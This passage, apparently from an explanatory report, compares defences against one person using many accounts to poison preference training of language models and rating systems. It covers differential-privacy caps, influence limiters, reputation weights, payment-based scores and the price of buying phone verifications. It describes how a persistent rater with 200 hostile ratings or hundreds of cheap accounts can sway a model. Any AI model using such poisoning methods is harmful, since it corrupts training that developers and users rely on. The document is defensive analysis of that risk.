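At ε = 8, the setting that improved the model, the guarantee offers little protection from manipulation because it barely limits even one user's influence. The method may protect better in practice than the guarantee implies, but Zhang and colleagues did not simulate an attack. Their guarantee also covers only a user's choices between answers and assumes that the prompts and answers are public, so it would not cover a persistent rater who also writes the prompts, as Hillel and colleagues' attacker did.

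The method can also exclude honest minorities, because it drops users whose requested change to the model is far from most others'. Dropping them lets it add less noise. If 90% of a batch of users ask for similar changes and the other 10% ask for a very different one, it drops the 10%. If the batch is much more divided than that, it is designed to stop. Chua and colleagues tested an earlier algorithm of this type on text and concluded that its assumptions, such as everyone's data coming from the same distribution, could be too restrictive for real use.

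Two papers address related problems. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply privacy protection only when training the reward model, and report better results than earlier private methods. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the comparisons that most affect training, or giving them less weight. This limits the effect of each comparison but not of each person, so someone could still gain influence by submitting 300 comparisons that each have an ordinary effect.

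No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a per-user limit stops a persistent rater in preference training. It would not be hard to repeat the test by Hillel and colleagues with 200 hostile ratings from one account, then with the same number spread over 20 accounts and over 200, each time with and without the limit.

### Letting raters earn influence

A fixed cap limits careful and careless raters equally. In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed giving raters more influence as their ratings prove useful. They summarised the method and its limits a year later in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

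Each time someone rates an item, the system records how that rating changed its prediction for another user. If that user later rates the same item, the system can calculate whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. The most damage a rater could do with their next rating must not exceed the total improvement from their past ratings plus a small starting allowance. Setting this allowance to c/n keeps the total damage from n fake accounts below c.

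For example, suppose c is 1 and n is 1,000, so a new rater has an allowance of 0.001. The system predicts a 50% chance that a user will like a film, and the new rater's thumbs-up would normally raise that to 90%. Error is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome. If the user dislikes the film, the thumbs-up would raise the error from 0.25 to 0.81, and that damage of 0.56 is far more than the allowance. The limiter therefore lets the rating move the prediction only to about 50.1%. If the user likes the film, the small improvement roughly doubles the rater's allowance. The rater has full influence after 11 correct ratings in a row on similar films.

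Resnick and Sami prove that, under mild technical assumptions, the combined net damage from n fake accounts cannot exceed a limit c, whatever order they rate in and however few honest raters there are. A fake account can build up influence with helpful ratings and then use it to do harm, but that harm can exceed the good it did first by at most c/n. Someone who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

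This protection also makes the system discard much of the information in honest newcomers' ratings. In the example, guarding against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand would take about ten more correct ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that every method with this guarantee must discard some genuine information, because a few ratings aren't enough to distinguish knowledge from luck. Among 1,000 accounts that guess at random on yes-or-no questions, about one will get the first ten right. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, a recommender can be safe only by ignoring all raters, including genuine ones.

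Three further weaknesses matter outside film recommendations. The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating, not ratings meant to distort later predictions. It also treats damage to all items as equally important, so an attacker could gain trust on trivial questions and then use it to do damage on a medical one. Finally, the method needs someone to judge the same item later, which seldom happens when a chatbot writes a new answer for each person.

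*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. This guarantee holds for several groups with incompatible tastes at once, so the protocol would suit communities that don't share one standard of quality.

### Minimum weights and real payments

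In some newer proposals, AI agents do the rating, and one person can create thousands of them. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) proposes that agents vote on what to add to a shared knowledge base. New agents start with a minimum weight and gain more as their contributions are accepted and their votes match final decisions. Each new identity has little influence, but a person's total influence still grows with the number of identities they create. If a newcomer counts a tenth as much as a trusted member, 1,000 newcomers outweigh 99 trusted members. Johnson acknowledges this and notes that someone can evade the maximum weight per account by splitting influence across several accounts. The influence limiter has a similar problem, since ten times as many fake accounts as the designer planned for can do ten times the damage.

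In Johnson's simulation with 100 agents, weighting by reputation increased the share of good items among those accepted. The increase was 3.2 percentage points when 40% of agents were honest and 6.9 points when 25% were. The population was fixed, so the simulation did not test a flood of new accounts. Reputation also depended partly on agreeing with the weighted majority, even when the majority was wrong.

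In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tie reputation to money, so the number of accounts doesn't matter. They studied a marketplace where AI agents buy online services, often for about a cent. A buyer's rating of an unfamiliar service depends on what other customers of the buyer's existing services have paid for. Suppose a buyer already pays a translation service, and an attacker wants to recommend a worthless service to that buyer. The attacker's fake customer must first pay the translation service, and the attacker never gets that money back. It then pays the worthless service, which costs the attacker only fees because the attacker owns that service.

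Ramji and colleagues prove that the worthless service's score can't exceed what the fake customers spent at the buyer's existing services. The limit is the same for one fake account that spends $10 as for 1,000 that spend a cent each. They tested the idea on 813 buyers who had spent $41,331 in total. Reaching the top of every buyer's list would cost $8,259 under their best method, compared with $358 under a common rule that counts shared customers. Their best method predicted a buyer's next new service almost as well, ranking the right one first for 22.8% of buyers, against 23.2% for the common rule.

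The protection is much weaker against attackers with smaller aims. Getting into every buyer's top 25 would cost $554, and reaching the top for the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost $291. The proof holds only if the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already pays and has never sold anything to an honest customer, so it doesn't cover a seller who builds up real business and then lets quality fall. Payment is also a weak sign of approval. In this market, 51.1% of customers paid a given service only once, and some of them may have tried it and disliked it.

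### What an account costs

Most rating systems don't involve payments, so they need other ways to make accounts expensive. Many sites require a code sent to a phone, but people can buy these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of the daily price of text-message verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, much of the supply comes from "SIM farms" that mass-produce fake accounts.

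Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reports that verifying an account costs an average of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X, 12 cents for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. At X's price, verifying the 300 accounts in the opening example would cost $30. The 200 hostile ratings that swayed the model in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues would cost $20, even with a limit of one rating per account. The full cost is higher because the attacker also has to create the accounts and keep the platform from noticing them. Public policy also affects the price. In the year to July 2025, the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan but only $0.10 in the United Kingdom, partly because SIM cards are expensive in Japan and buyers need photo identification.

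Other measures add waiting time or require more accounts. The table shows what someone would need in order to submit 300 ratings under each measure alone:

| Measure | What 300 ratings require |
|---|---|
| Phone verification and one rating per account | 300 verifications, for $24 at Facebook's price or $306 at WhatsApp's |
| Minimum account age of 30 days and one rating per account | 300 accounts opened a month earlier |
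| One rating per account per day | 300 accounts for one day, or 30 accounts for ten days |
| Random invitations to 10% of accounts, one rating each | About 3,000 accounts |

Having to wait seriously hinders someone who wants to influence ratings during breaking news, but a patient attacker can open accounts in advance and reuse them. Time can still be a useful measure of commitment. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a customer had paid a service, instead of the amount paid, their method ranked the right service first for 25.5% of buyers. Forging that record takes one day for each day counted, though they could not express the delay as a price.

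Inviting randomly selected users to rate, as X does when it solicits ratings of notes, forces an attacker to have more accounts. It can also increase the share of ratings that come from real users, because fake accounts always volunteer, whereas most real users never rate anything. Suppose a service has a million real users and 300 fake accounts. If only 1,000 real users volunteer a rating, 23% of the ratings are fake. If the service invites 10% of all accounts and 5% of the invited real users respond, it gets about 5,000 real ratings and 30 fake ones, so 0.6% are fake. This second benefit disappears if the attacker owns a large share of all accounts, or if hardly any real users respond.

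An official identity document would be much harder to obtain in bulk than a phone code. But requiring one would keep out people who have no such document or don't want to give it to a chatbot company. A platform therefore has to weigh how many fake accounts each check prevents against how many real users it turns away.

### Who loses influence

Any system in which users earn influence disadvantages newcomers most. Privacy-minded users can remain newcomers forever, because someone who rates without signing in, or opens a new account every few months, never builds up a record. A developer can apply a one-off cap before deleting user IDs, but enforcing a limit for years requires keeping user records for that long.

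A flat cap disadvantages experts. A pharmacist who rates 300 answers about drug interactions may know more about them than 300 casual users do, but a total limit of ten ratings discards nearly all of that knowledge. A small loss of this kind appeared in Johnson's simulation, where removing a cap that kept reputation from concentrating in a few agents raised the share of accepted items that were good by 1.2 points in the milder scenario and 0.8 points in the harsher one. The influence limiter gives experts more weight only after they have proved themselves on items that other people later judge.

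A cap can also weaken a correction that only one person can make. Suppose a model gives the right answer about a rare disease 1% of the time, and one patient knows what is wrong with its other answers. With user-level privacy at ε = 1, that patient's feedback can raise the figure to at most about 2.7%. Adjusting the cap can't separate this patient from a liar, because the same limit applies to each person whatever they say. A developer can instead treat an unusual report as a reason to check the answer against medical sources, and correct the model if the report is right.
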